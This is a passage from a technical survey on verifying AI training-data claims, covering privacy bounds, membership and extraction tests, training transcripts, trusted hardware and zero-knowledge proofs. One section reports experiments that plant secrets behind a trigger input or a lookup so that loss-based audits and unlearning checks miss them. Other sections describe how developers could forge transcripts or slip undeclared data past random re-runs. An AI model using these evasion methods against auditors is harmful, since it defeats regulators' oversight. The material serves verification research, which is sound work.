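Private training also reduces extraction more than the bounds guarantee. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide to private training, cites an experiment in which ε = 320 cut the success of an extraction attack on language models fifteenfold. By the formula above, a secret would need about 475 bits of min-entropy to be safe at that ε, so the bound guarantees almost nothing in this case. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) points out that a developer who doesn't need protection against membership inference can use a much larger ε against reconstruction, and lose less accuracy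 because training needs less noise. A verifier would want the developer to choose roughly this setting.

### Detecting a collection while each record stays hidden

The limit of e^ε applies to removing one record. If a newspaper's k articles are k records, removing them all can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε for each article. As *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains, a group of k records is therefore protected only at the level of kε.

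If a developer trains on 1,000 articles with an ε of 0.01 for each, a test for one article at a false positive rate of 0.1% can have a true positive rate of at most 0.101%, so the article is practically undetectable. For the whole collection of k = 1,000 articles, kε is 10 and the limit rises to 99.995%. The kε rule is slightly loose. Applying the single-record limit 1,000 times in a row, as Che and colleagues do in their analysis of duplicated records, gives 98.9%, and some training procedure reaches that figure. A secret that occurs in only one of the articles still has the full protection of ε = 0.01.

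The guarantee allows a verifier to detect the collection but doesn't ensure detection, since the noise may still hide the signal. It also sets a minimum size for a detectable collection. A test with 95% true positives and 0.1% false positives needs at least nine records at ε = 1 and about 850 at ε = 0.01, and a real test would need many more.

Strong protection also weakens the evidence about a single text. A test result can multiply or divide the odds of membership by at most e^ε. If 10% of the candidate texts are members, a positive result at ε = 1 can raise a text's probability of membership to at most 23%, and a negative result can lower it to no lower than 3.9%. At ε = 8, a positive result could raise it to 99.7%. A developer who trains with a very small ε can truthfully say that its model protects every document, but a regulator with query access has almost no way to check a claim about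 any one of them.

Experiments on image classifiers give a mixed picture of what survives private training. The researchers who invented dataset inference expected that values of ε strong enough to protect single records would probably not interfere with it. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, tested this at ε = 3 on three sets of small images, together with two kinds of mark:

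- **Secret images with odd labels.** The owner trains the model to give wrong labels to 100 unusual images. Private training cut the share of these labels that the model reproduced from at least 97% to between 12% and 36%.
- **Radioactive data.** The owner alters 10% of the training images in a common direction. The evidence became weaker, by about two thirds on one set and hardly at all on another, but remained strong enough for a positive result.
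- **Dataset inference.** The p-values stayed below 10⁻³⁰ on all three sets.

This fits the calculation, because detecting the 100 unusual images depends on the model memorizing individual outliers, while thousands of altered images push the model in the same direction. The result for dataset inference is less informative than it looks, since that test can also flag models trained independently on similar data. Privacy protection also reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 38%.

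### When loss and extraction disagree

An audit that measures only loss can go wrong in both directions, and famous text is the simplest case. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, point out that differential privacy limits how much a record changes the model's behaviour, while extraction depends on how likely the model is to produce the text at all. If a model would recite a well-known passage after training on other copies, it can satisfy a strict guarantee and still recite the passage, because removing one copy changes nothing. Che and colleagues show that in every such case the secret is too guessable for the bound to protect it. The extractor's prior knowledge includes the rest of the training data, so a passage with another copy there has no min-entropy left.

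Liu and colleagues also compared four membership scores with the probability of extraction on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on Enron emails. The plain loss and Min-K% followed extraction risk fairly closely. The zlib ratio and the comparison with a reference model followed it less closely, which fits Hayes and colleagues' result with LiRA. Adjusting a score for how predictable a text is can therefore make it better at detecting membership but worse at identifying texts that can be extracted.

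Che and colleagues prove that the two can come apart completely.

A model can memorize a secret strongly enough for a membership test to detect it, yet leave the secret impractical to extract. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens might initially give every token equal probability, for a loss of 10.8 per token. After training on a 20-token secret, it might divide its probability equally among four tokens at each step, the correct one and three random decoys. The loss on the secret would fall to 1.4 per token, which any membership test would detect, but an extractor would have to choose among 4²⁰, or about a trillion, equally likely candidates. Researchers achieved a smaller version of this on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, hiding each secret among 256 candidates. A loss test separated the secrets from held-out text perfectly, but a list of 16 guesses contained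 the secret in one case out of 16, the rate expected by chance.

A verifier would want every model to behave this way, but the researchers had to build the decoys into the training data, and it is an open question whether ordinary training ever produces the same pattern. The pattern is also fragile, because even a slight preference for the correct token at each step would let an extractor recover the whole secret.

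A model can also reproduce a text only when given a particular input unrelated to the text. When a verifier computes the loss on the text itself, the model behaves as if it had never trained on it. Che and colleagues created this behaviour by fine-tuning two models with about 1.5 billion parameters. The models produced the secret text in at least 98% of attempts when given the special input, and essentially never when given the text's own opening.

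Ordinary fine-tuning did not hide the secrets completely. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best of five common membership scores caught 8% to 23% at a false positive rate of 5%. For secrets of 16 tokens it caught at least 94%, and LiRA detected secrets of every length. To hide the secrets completely, the researchers left the original model unchanged and put a separate lookup in front of it that returned the secret for the special input. Every membership test then did about as well as guessing, including LiRA, with an AUC of 0.500.

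Such a lookup is part of the service, not the model, so a verifier who tests only the weights would also miss it. A verifier who queries only the service would have to find the right input. This matters most for exclusion claims. If a regulator computes the loss on a set of forbidden documents and finds nothing unusual, users may still be able to obtain them, particularly if the developer wants to deceive the regulator. The threat requires control over the training run or the service, so someone who can only add documents to another party's training data can't produce the full effect.

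Checks on deletion have the same weakness. Che and colleagues planted one secret in the ordinary way and another behind a special input, then applied standard forgetting methods until the model passed an automated check. In four combinations of model and method, recovery of the ordinary secret fell to between 2% and 12%. The special input still recovered the other secret every time in three combinations and 81% of the time in the fourth.

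An audit can test for extraction directly. Liu and colleagues propose measuring a text's safety by the average number of queries an extractor would need, which they estimate from how highly the model ranks each correct token. The estimate assumes that the best way to extract a passage is to supply the words that come before it. This assumption held in all their experiments, but it would fail if a developer made a passage retrievable only through an unrelated input.

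### What the guarantee does not cover

Most large models have no differential privacy guarantee. When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, at only a billion parameters. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2. The model showed no detectable memorization in a test on about a million samples of its training data. But it answered only 11% of TriviaQA questions correctly, against 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size, and its overall performance was similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

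The entropy threshold can't be applied to any other model, because there is no ε to put into it. A verifier has to rely on experiments like those of Hayes and colleagues, whose results are not guaranteed to hold for a different model.

The meaning of a stated ε depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma's record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a long article consists of several records and has weaker protection than an ε of 2 would give a single record. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each repeat as a separate record. For a secret in a document that appeared seven times, kε is 14, and the min-entropy needed for the 1% risk rises from 16 bits to about 33. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the model's announcement, that the model learns essentially nothing about a fact that occurs in only one sequence but can generally provide a fact that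 many sequences contain.

The list of sources is unprotected for the same reason. Suppose that xAI had trained Grok on 100,000 court opinions from Justia with an ε of 0.01 for each. The limit for the whole collection would be an ε of 1,000, which is no limit in practice, so a rival could look for the collection as freely as before. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) observes that most definitions of privacy protect specific pieces of data and not the statistical properties of a dataset, which can leak separately. For example, *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) describes an attack that generates many samples from a fine-tuned model and uses them to estimate the make-up of the private data. *QuanText* (2026), a study of how to share text without revealing such properties, also notes that differential privacy protects them only weakly.

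A developer could in principle treat each source as a single record and add enough noise to hide it. The model could then learn very little that only one source contains, so the developer would gain little from finding a better source than its competitors have.

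## Checking exclusion and completeness claims with a record of the training run

For a treaty or a safety regulation, the most important claim may be that a developer did not use certain data. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could agree to ban data that might help someone build biological or chemical weapons. Suppose such a treaty bans training on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, and a developer says it has complied. The verifier queries the model with a collection of these sequences and finds that the model's loss on them is no lower than its loss on comparable sequences from outside the training data.

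### Why queries cannot show that data was left out

A test may find nothing because it is too weak. If training on a sequence improves its score by only 0.1 standard deviations, a pooled test needs thousands of sequences to detect their use reliably. With 500 sequences in each group and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test has about a 7% chance of detecting their use. If the verifier initially put the chance of cheating at 20%, a negative result should lower that estimate only to 19%.

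A more powerful test would still cover only the sequences that the verifier has, and the developer may have used others from its own laboratory or a private collection. It may also have disguised the data, a possibility that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) raise in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. As Che and colleagues showed, a developer who controls the training can also hide a text from every test based on the loss.

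Completeness claims are even harder to check with queries. If a developer lists ten datasets and says there were no others, perfect tests for those ten could confirm that it used them all, but would not show whether it also used an eleventh.

Arms inspectors have the same difficulty. As Harack and colleagues point out, a state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no similarly simple way to prove that it lacks one. Inspectors therefore usually start with each state's declaration of its sites and activities and look for omissions and inconsistencies. This is easier when the activities depend on a finite resource that inspectors can measure, because the more of it the declared activities account for, the less is left for undeclared ones.

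Training has a similar structure. A model's final weights are its starting weights plus a finite series of updates, each calculated from a batch of data. If the verifier could account for every update, it would have a complete list of the training data. It could then check the exclusion claim by searching that list for virus sequences.

### The transcript and the seed

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a protocol for this purpose called Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer gives the verifier the full training transcript and the code. Checkpoints, the weights the developer saved at regular intervals, divide the run into segments. The verifier then has to decide whether the run in the transcript produced the final model.

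Repeating the whole training run would come close to settling whether the transcript is true. But a government that did this for every model would need to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined, so the verifier needs cheaper ways to detect a false transcript.

A developer could fake a training transcript by claiming that the random starting weights happened to be almost identical to the final ones, so that hardly any training was necessary. It could also construct artificial data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, if it knows the weights at that point in training.

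Choi and colleagues prevent both tricks by taking the choice of starting weights and data order away from the developer. They use a cryptographic hash function H, which turns any file into a short, random-looking string that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. The developer computes a seed from the whole dataset:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random number generators turn s into the starting weights and the order in which the developer must use the data. The last items in that order are the held-out set, which is not used in training. The verifier can repeat the calculation and check that the transcript begins with the right weights.

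Suppose the developer trained on a million documents, including 5,000 virus sequences, and declares only the other 995,000. The shorter list gives a different seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the documents, so the recorded checkpoints do not match the declared data. The developer could try other values of r until one happened to fit. Choi and colleagues argue informally, without a proof, that this would take an impractical number of attempts, because large networks with different starting weights usually end up with very different final weights.

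The developer can still lie in a simpler way, by computing the seed from the clean list, following the resulting order, and adding the virus sequences in between without recording them. The seed does not protect against this, so the verifier has to examine the training itself.

### Testing each segment for fresh memorization

Right after a model has trained on a document, its loss on that document is unusually low. To measure this effect, Choi and colleagues compare the document d with the held-out set under the same weights W:

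M(d, W) = average loss on the held-out set − loss on d

The jump after segment i is the change in this measure between two checkpoints:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

For example, suppose that before a segment the held-out texts have an average loss of 3.00 and a document in the segment has a loss of 3.10, so M is −0.10. After the segment, the losses are 2.98 and 2.95, so M is 0.03 and the jump is 0.13. The model's general improvement lowered both losses, and subtracting the document's loss from the held-out average removes that shared effect.

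A verifier with a record of the training run has better conditions for testing than a newspaper with only the finished model. Each document serves as its own comparison, and the held-out texts are a random sample of the same data, so distribution shift is not a problem. The verifier can also test a document before later updates have overwritten most of the effect of training on it.

To check whether the developer followed the required order, the verifier finds the median jump for documents drawn from the whole run and counts how many of a segment's documents exceed it. If the segment had nothing to do with the checkpoint, each document would have a 50% chance of exceeding the median, and the probability that at least 70 out of 100 would do so is about 1 in 25,000.

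The same measurements can expose some forgeries. A developer might join the beginning of one run to the end of another that used secret data. In an experiment that joined two runs this way, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and the model's memorization of the earlier segments disappeared. The developer could hide the abrupt change by inserting fake checkpoints made from weighted averages of the two models. But these checkpoints showed no memorization of the data they had supposedly just been trained on.

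### An upper bound on skipped data

A developer may also declare data that it did not use, for instance to exaggerate how much safety training it did. To detect this, the verifier looks at documents with unusually small jumps. Take the lowest 10% of jumps in the held-out set as the cut-off. By definition, 10% of held-out documents fall below it, while documents that the model has just trained on rarely do. Let F be the share of a group of documents below the cut-off. If the developer skipped a share κ of a segment, the skipped documents behave like held-out ones:

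F(segment) = (1 − κ) × F(documents used) + κ × F(held-out)

The first term on the right cannot be negative, so

κ ≤ λ = F(segment) / F(held-out)

The verifier can calculate λ without knowing which documents the developer skipped. In this invented example, 0.5% of the documents the developer used fall below the cut-off.

| Share of the segment skipped | F(segment) | Upper bound λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 5% |
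| 5% | 0.98% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 53% |
| 95% | 9.53% | 95% |

Choi and colleagues tested the bound at the same four levels on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass over the data, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. With a sample of 1% of the training data, λ distinguished honest segments from all three levels of skipping, over 20 random repetitions. Because λ is only an upper limit, a high value does not prove that the developer skipped anything, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to examine more closely.

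They also tested Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, for which EleutherAI has published the checkpoints and the exact data order. The memorization effect was clearer in the larger models. In the smallest, it faded towards the end of training, when the updates get smaller, and λ was too loose to be useful. In the largest, it was still clear at the end, and λ stayed around 5% for honest training even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints. This trend is encouraging, but a billion parameters is very small by current standards.

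The tests take about 1.3% as much compute as training. For each segment, the verifier computes losses on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size. Two are drawn from the segment's own documents, with losses computed under the checkpoints before and after the segment. The third comes from the rest of the training data and the fourth from the held-out set. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3.

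### Re-running segments to find added data

These tests do not detect undeclared additions. Choi and colleagues simulated them by adding either 50% more web text of the same kind or 5% more computer code to one segment of the GPT-2 run. With a 1% sample, the memorization test showed nothing unusual in either case. The model had memorized all the declared documents as expected, and the verifier had no copies of the added ones to test. The need for copies is the main weakness of queries, and access to every checkpoint does not remove it.

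Two other checks did reveal the additions. The weights moved further during the altered segment than during its neighbours, which made it look suspicious. The researchers then re-ran the segment from the previous checkpoint, using only the declared data, and measured how far the result was from the reported weights:

error = distance between the re-run and reported weights / average distance that the two runs moved from the previous checkpoint

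Random variation in the hardware causes some error even in an honest re-run, so the verifier sets a tolerance based on repeated honest runs. The additions produced clearly larger errors. On the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, re-running also detected an addition of about 3% to one segment.

Re-running training is a much more direct test, because its outcome depends on everything that changed the weights, whether or not the verifier has a copy. But re-running just one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run takes nearly 6% as much computation as the whole run, so the protocol re-runs only the segments that failed a check requiring little computation and a few chosen at random. The random ones are necessary because a developer who added a little data to every segment would increase all the weight changes evenly, and none would stand out.

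Random checks work well only if the undeclared data is spread across many segments of the training run. The table assumes a run with 1,000 segments, no visible outliers, and a re-run that always detects an addition.

| Segments with undeclared data | Chance of detection, 5 re-runs | 20 re-runs | 260 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
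| 10 | 5% | 18% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 26% |

The option in the last column would cost about a quarter as much as training the model. An 18% chance of exposure might still deter a company that cares about its reputation. Choi et al. and Harack et al. both assume an opponent that cheats only when it expects not to be caught.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments, so it can't yet detect copyright violations. It could easily miss virus sequences too. If a developer added 100 million tokens of them to a run of 10 trillion, all in one of 1,000 segments, they would make up 1% of that segment, less than any addition in the experiments. The resulting error might well be within the tolerance for hardware variation. For a large model, a transcript can therefore support a claim like "at least 95% of the training was on this data" much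 better than "none of it was on that."

### Recording every step

Newer protocols try to close this gap by recording more of the run. *Training Witnesses* records every step, whereas the GPT-2 transcript had one checkpoint per 1,000 steps. Each record contains a hash of the batch and short fingerprints, from before and after the step, of the weights and the optimizer's state (the running averages that help determine the next update). The records form a signed chain, so the developer cannot remove or change one later without breaking it. Software then re-runs a random 1% of the steps.

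The fingerprint of the weights is a projection of each weight matrix onto a small number of fixed random directions. It is meant to prevent small, targeted changes, because changing only a few weights also changes the fingerprint. To keep the fingerprint the same, a developer would have to change many weights at once, which a re-run is more likely to detect.

Liu and Sharma tested their protocol on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest model, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. When 1% of training steps were re-run, it detected added data with near certainty in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour in a model. Choi and colleagues' statistical method did not reliably detect additions in the same comparison.

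Re-running a random sample of steps can still miss small additions of data. If each step has a 1% chance of being re-run, a developer who adds data to 300 steps has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, but one who adds data to only ten steps has about a 90% chance. At the batch size of the GPT-2 experiment, ten steps contain about 4.9 million tokens. At one token per letter, that is enough for around 160 coronavirus genomes of about 30,000 letters each.

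The chain also contains a hash of the data, which a verifier can use to check whether a particular fragment was in the declared training data. If the fragment is an exact copy of a banned sequence, this check gives far better evidence than the model's loss on it, but it would miss a disguised copy because the match has to be exact. If the developer publishes the chain, a competitor that has Justia's court opinions could look them up too, without having to worry about false positives.

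The practical version also relies on a program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the records. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the developer cannot forge its output. This assumption may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, one of their intended uses, but it is a strong one to make about a government with its own intelligence agencies.

*SciCheck* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a developer could prepare only the segments it expects the verifier to check. The developer combines the hashes of its checkpoints into a single commitment and publishes it at the end of each pass over the data. After that, a public source of randomness, such as the next block of a blockchain, determines which segments the verifier will re-run. The developer can delete the other checkpoints, which saves a lot of storage.

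Chips could also provide independent evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a signed hash of the part of the model in their memory. The developer could not easily alter these records afterwards, so its transcript would have to be consistent with them.

### Different chips and changing data

The verifier needs suitable hardware to re-run a segment, because two types of graphics processor (GPU) can give different answers to the same calculation if they add numbers in a different order and round along the way. For example, a chip that kept only four digits would get 1,000 for 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it added from left to right, but 1,001 if it added the two small numbers first. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different GPU types can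 have similar overall accuracy but make very different individual predictions.

The more an honest re-run varies, the higher the tolerance has to be, and the more undeclared data can go undetected. The 2024 proposal rounds intermediate results so that small differences do not accumulate. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead aims to reproduce a GPU's rounding behaviour on an ordinary processor, so that an auditor does not need the same GPU. Choi and colleagues suggest that, when the hardware is expensive, the verifier could ask the developer to re-run a chosen segment and save more closely spaced checkpoints, then repeat the request on part of that segment until the remaining piece is small enough for the verifier to check itself.

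Reinforcement learning, which developers use extensively to train current models, causes a more basic problem. The model generates much of its own training data during training, so there is no complete dataset to hash in advance. If the data arrives in large batches, the developer can compute a new seed for each one, but this does not work when every step depends on the one before. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the developer did not generate the data in a way that would help with a forgery, but do not specify how to check this. A step-by-step record like that of *Training Witnesses* does not depend on a fixed order, so it should in principle suit reinforcement learning better, but its experiments covered only ordinary pre-training.

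It is also unknown whether fresh memorization can still be measured when a developer trains with differential privacy, which Choi and colleagues leave for future work. Differential privacy limits the effect of each record, so the signal would probably be weaker, and the verifier would have to rely more on re-running segments of the training run.

### The parts of a ban that a transcript cannot check

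A transcript describes only one training run, so verifying a treaty also requires knowing what else the developer has been doing. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four parts, and the table shows how each applies to the ban on virus sequences.

| What the verifier must establish | How a developer could break the ban |
|---|---|
| The declared runs happened as described | It trains on the sequences and leaves them out of the transcript |
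| The declared data and models comply | It declares the sequences in disguised form, and the verifier overlooks them |
| The declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale | It trains a second model on the same chips without declaring it |
| There are no large undeclared data centres | It trains the second model somewhere else |

Proof-of-Training-Data covers only the first row. For the second, the verifier has to search trillions of tokens for something that may not look like genetic data. Baker and colleagues propose checking whether token frequencies are normal for the declared kind of data, tracing random samples to public datasets or suppliers, and having an AI model inspect the data. They caution that someone could have planted a hidden message in a public dataset, so even a correct origin isn't conclusive.

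They also point out that a developer could submit a training program that ignores the data and copies in weights prepared earlier. Re-running it would reproduce the reported checkpoints perfectly. To prevent this, the verifier could require the code to have the standard structure of training, with separate functions for the loss, the direction of each update and the update itself, and run each function in isolation.

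For the third row, the verifier adds up the computing power that the declared runs needed and compares it with what the data centre supplied. One version of the calculation is

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (a chip's peak operations per hour × utilization)

where utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. Suppose that a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips that can do 10¹⁵ per second. At a utilization of 40%, the run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, but at 50% it takes only 5.6 million. A developer who achieves 50% and convinces the verifier that it was 40% has about 1.4 million chip-hours to spare, or roughly 640 chips running for 90 days.

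That would be enough to train a smaller model on virus sequences, or to continue training an existing large one. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that takes thousands of advanced chips for several months. Verifying a rule about 90% of a large model's training data is within that scope, but verifying a rule about all of it may not be, because breaking such a rule could take very little computing. They think security features built into chips, or devices that record the data passing between chips, might eventually reveal smaller violations, but both need a lot of development. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but a small violation needs few accomplices, so there may be nobody to report it.

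Harack and colleagues propose checks that start before training. The developer would submit a training plan containing the data, code and settings, and the verifier would issue a licence that unlocks the chips if the plan complied. Afterwards, a proof of training would have to show that the run followed the plan. They estimate that states would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on data-centre computing. They would also test what the finished model can do, because it might acquire dangerous abilities from harmless data.

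### What the developer would have to show

The protocol of Choi and colleagues requires the developer to give the verifier its complete training data, code and weights. This is far more than the summary that xAI refused to publish in California. The researchers assume that the verifier will keep everything secret, and they leave the protection of that information to future work.

The developer might be able to hand over only hashes at first and supply the data and weights later, on a secure computer cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a similar arrangement, in which a data centre operator sends its transcripts to a mutually trusted facility to be partly re-run. Cryptographic proofs could in theory avoid disclosing the data and weights even there, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving a training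 run as much harder than proving that a finished model produced a given answer.

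## Running the tests without handing over the data

A verifier needs the developer's data, code and weights to check a training transcript, but many disputes depend on a single fact about them. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on Justia's court opinions, and xAI will let someone check as long as its data stays secret. The regulator then needs an intermediary, which could be a team of lawyers in a locked room, a computing facility that neither side controls, a tamper-resistant chip or a mathematical proof.

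### Inspection rooms in copyright cases

Courts in the United States already use locked rooms, as in the authors' lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic. In the OpenAI case, the computer could not be connected to the internet, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism reports that this was the first time OpenAI let outsiders view its training data, and that the outsiders could take notes but not copy anything. The *Bartz v Anthropic stipulation re training data* also requires a directory of the data that briefly describes its layout and format.

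These rules stop copies from leaving the building, but the people inside can still read the names of the datasets and browse their contents. Keeping xAI's sources secret would therefore depend on the other side's lawyers and experts obeying the court's confidentiality order.

The news publishers' case against OpenAI shows how long such a search can take. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching its training datasets efficiently. The court then ordered a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers erased evidence the lawyers had gathered, according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024).

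In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI. In their brief, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI could search its data all along, had already done so, and concealed this until they questioned its witness a second time in April 2026. They count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences in the dispute, which also concerns ChatGPT's stored conversations. They want OpenAI to pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent in the sandbox. OpenAI had previously denied wrongdoing in the copyright litigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

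If the allegation is true, OpenAI could have answered much faster by running the search itself, but the publishers would have had no way to check its answer. Even in the sandbox, the publishers depended on OpenAI, because they worked on its computers, where its engineers could erase their results, and could search only the data it had loaded.

### A facility that neither side controls

A jointly trusted facility would mean that the developer no longer controls the computers, and earlier commitments would determine which data the developer has to bring. A commitment has to fix the data without revealing it, and an ordinary hash does not always keep the data hidden. If xAI published the hash of a file of court opinions from Justia, a competitor with the same file could hash its own copy and see that the hashes matched. xAI could prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before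 hashing and keeping the string secret.

The regulator's question would then go through five steps:

1. While training Grok, xAI publishes commitments to its data files and to the finished weights.
2. When the dispute arises, xAI sends the files, weights and random strings to the facility, and the regulator sends Justia's opinions.
3. The facility recomputes the commitments and stops if any of them differ.
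4. It runs a search program that both sides have read and approved.
5. It reports whether the program found the collection, and erases everything.

Neither side sees the other's material, but both must trust the facility's staff, computers and security. Recomputing the commitments takes little computing power. Ten trillion tokens are about 40 terabytes of text, which one processor can hash in about 11 hours at a gigabyte per second. Showing that the weights came from this data takes much more, because the facility has to re-run parts of the training.

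A facility that both sides trust is still only a proposal, and agreeing on one may be the hardest part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order." *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) argues that a suitable third party rarely exists, since it would need rare expertise, strong security and access to trade secrets. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) adds that auditors have typically been for-profit firms paid by the companies they audit. Two states could build a facility together, but a newspaper could hardly build one with a developer it is suing.

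### Hardware that signs the answer

Some processors can do part of the facility's job inside the developer's own data centre. A trusted execution environment isolates a program and its data from the rest of the computer, including the owner's operating system. It also signs a statement identifying the program, and anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's help. xAI could run the agreed search program in such an environment and send the regulator only a signed message with the hash of the program, the hash of the data and the answer.

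For years only ordinary processors offered this protection, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical. It instead lets an unprotected GPU do the heavy computing while the secure processor recomputes random parts of the GPU's work. Newer GPUs have their own protected modes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs.

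*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU to sign a statement of which data a training run used. A large dataset does not fit in protected memory, so it stays on a disk that the developer controls, and the developer could swap files after the chip has hashed them. The software therefore hashes each record when the training program reads it. Training reads the records in random order, so the software turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers modulo a large prime, which gives the same result in any order. For example, if three records give 5, 7 and 3 and the prime is 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6. The software hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so the result also changes if someone swaps two records in the dataset.

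Training a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters took 425 minutes with these checks and 401 without them. The checks slowed fine-tuning of models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters by at most about 2%. Both comparisons used the same secure machine, so they don't include any slowdown from the secure mode itself. Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per record of 1,024 tokens. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would need about 6,600 processor-hours, which is very little compared with the computation needed to train on them.

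Chantasantitam and colleagues also had the hardware sign statistics about a whole dataset, and a search for Justia's opinions would be the same kind of job. The checks slowed this work more. When the data stayed on disk, they lengthened the analysis from 332 minutes to 577, because hashing a record took about two thirds as long as analysing it.

The regulator has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, which would be difficult in a treaty between the United States and China because both companies are American. The design also assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware or infers its secrets from side effects such as timing. But in an audit, the owner of the machines has the strongest motive to tamper with them. The experiments used a single GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could mix compliant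 and malicious chips in one cluster.

### Proofs of the training itself

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a facility or a chip maker. It is a piece of data that lets anyone check the stated result of a computation without learning its hidden inputs.

ZKAudit, a system built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, works in two stages. In the first, the developer publishes commitments to its data and trains the model in an order drawn from a public source of randomness. For each batch, the developer proves that training on the committed data turned the old weights into the new ones. In the second stage, the auditor can send any function, such as a check for whether the data contains any of these opinions. The developer computes the answer and proves that it used the committed data. The regulator would see the commitments, the proofs, the answer and Grok's architecture, which ZKAudit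 does not hide.

The cheapest audits cost $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Audits are hard to scale up because the developer must produce a proof for every step of training. The table gives the time per step for ZKAudit and three other systems. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the figure for Kaizen, a system from 2024. The last two rows come from *zkDL* (2023) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025).

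| System | Model | Time to prove one training step |
|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | 48 to 328 seconds for one image, depending on precision |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| zkDL | Neural network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Fine-tuning proofs | Language model, training only a small set of weights | 17 to 31 seconds |

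At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years for a network of only ten million parameters. zkDL is far faster at the same size, but a model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger. Proving fine-tuning is more realistic. Ten thousand steps would take two to four days to prove one after another, and a laptop can check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* compares a zero-knowledge system, which requires no trusted party, with a trusted auditor who repeats the training. For a simple statistical model trained on 262,144 items, the zero-knowledge system needed 72 seconds and 350 megabytes. With the auditor, the whole job took 7 seconds and 106 kilobytes.

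### Proving a score instead of the training

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer proves how the finished model behaves, without proving how it was trained. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. The auditor then picks a text, and the developer proves the committed model's loss on it. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't adjust the model to the auditor's choice.

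For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on one GPU. A proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes 131 seconds, and the auditor can check it in less than half a second. These times add up separate measurements of the model's main operations on artificial numbers, so a complete system might be slower.

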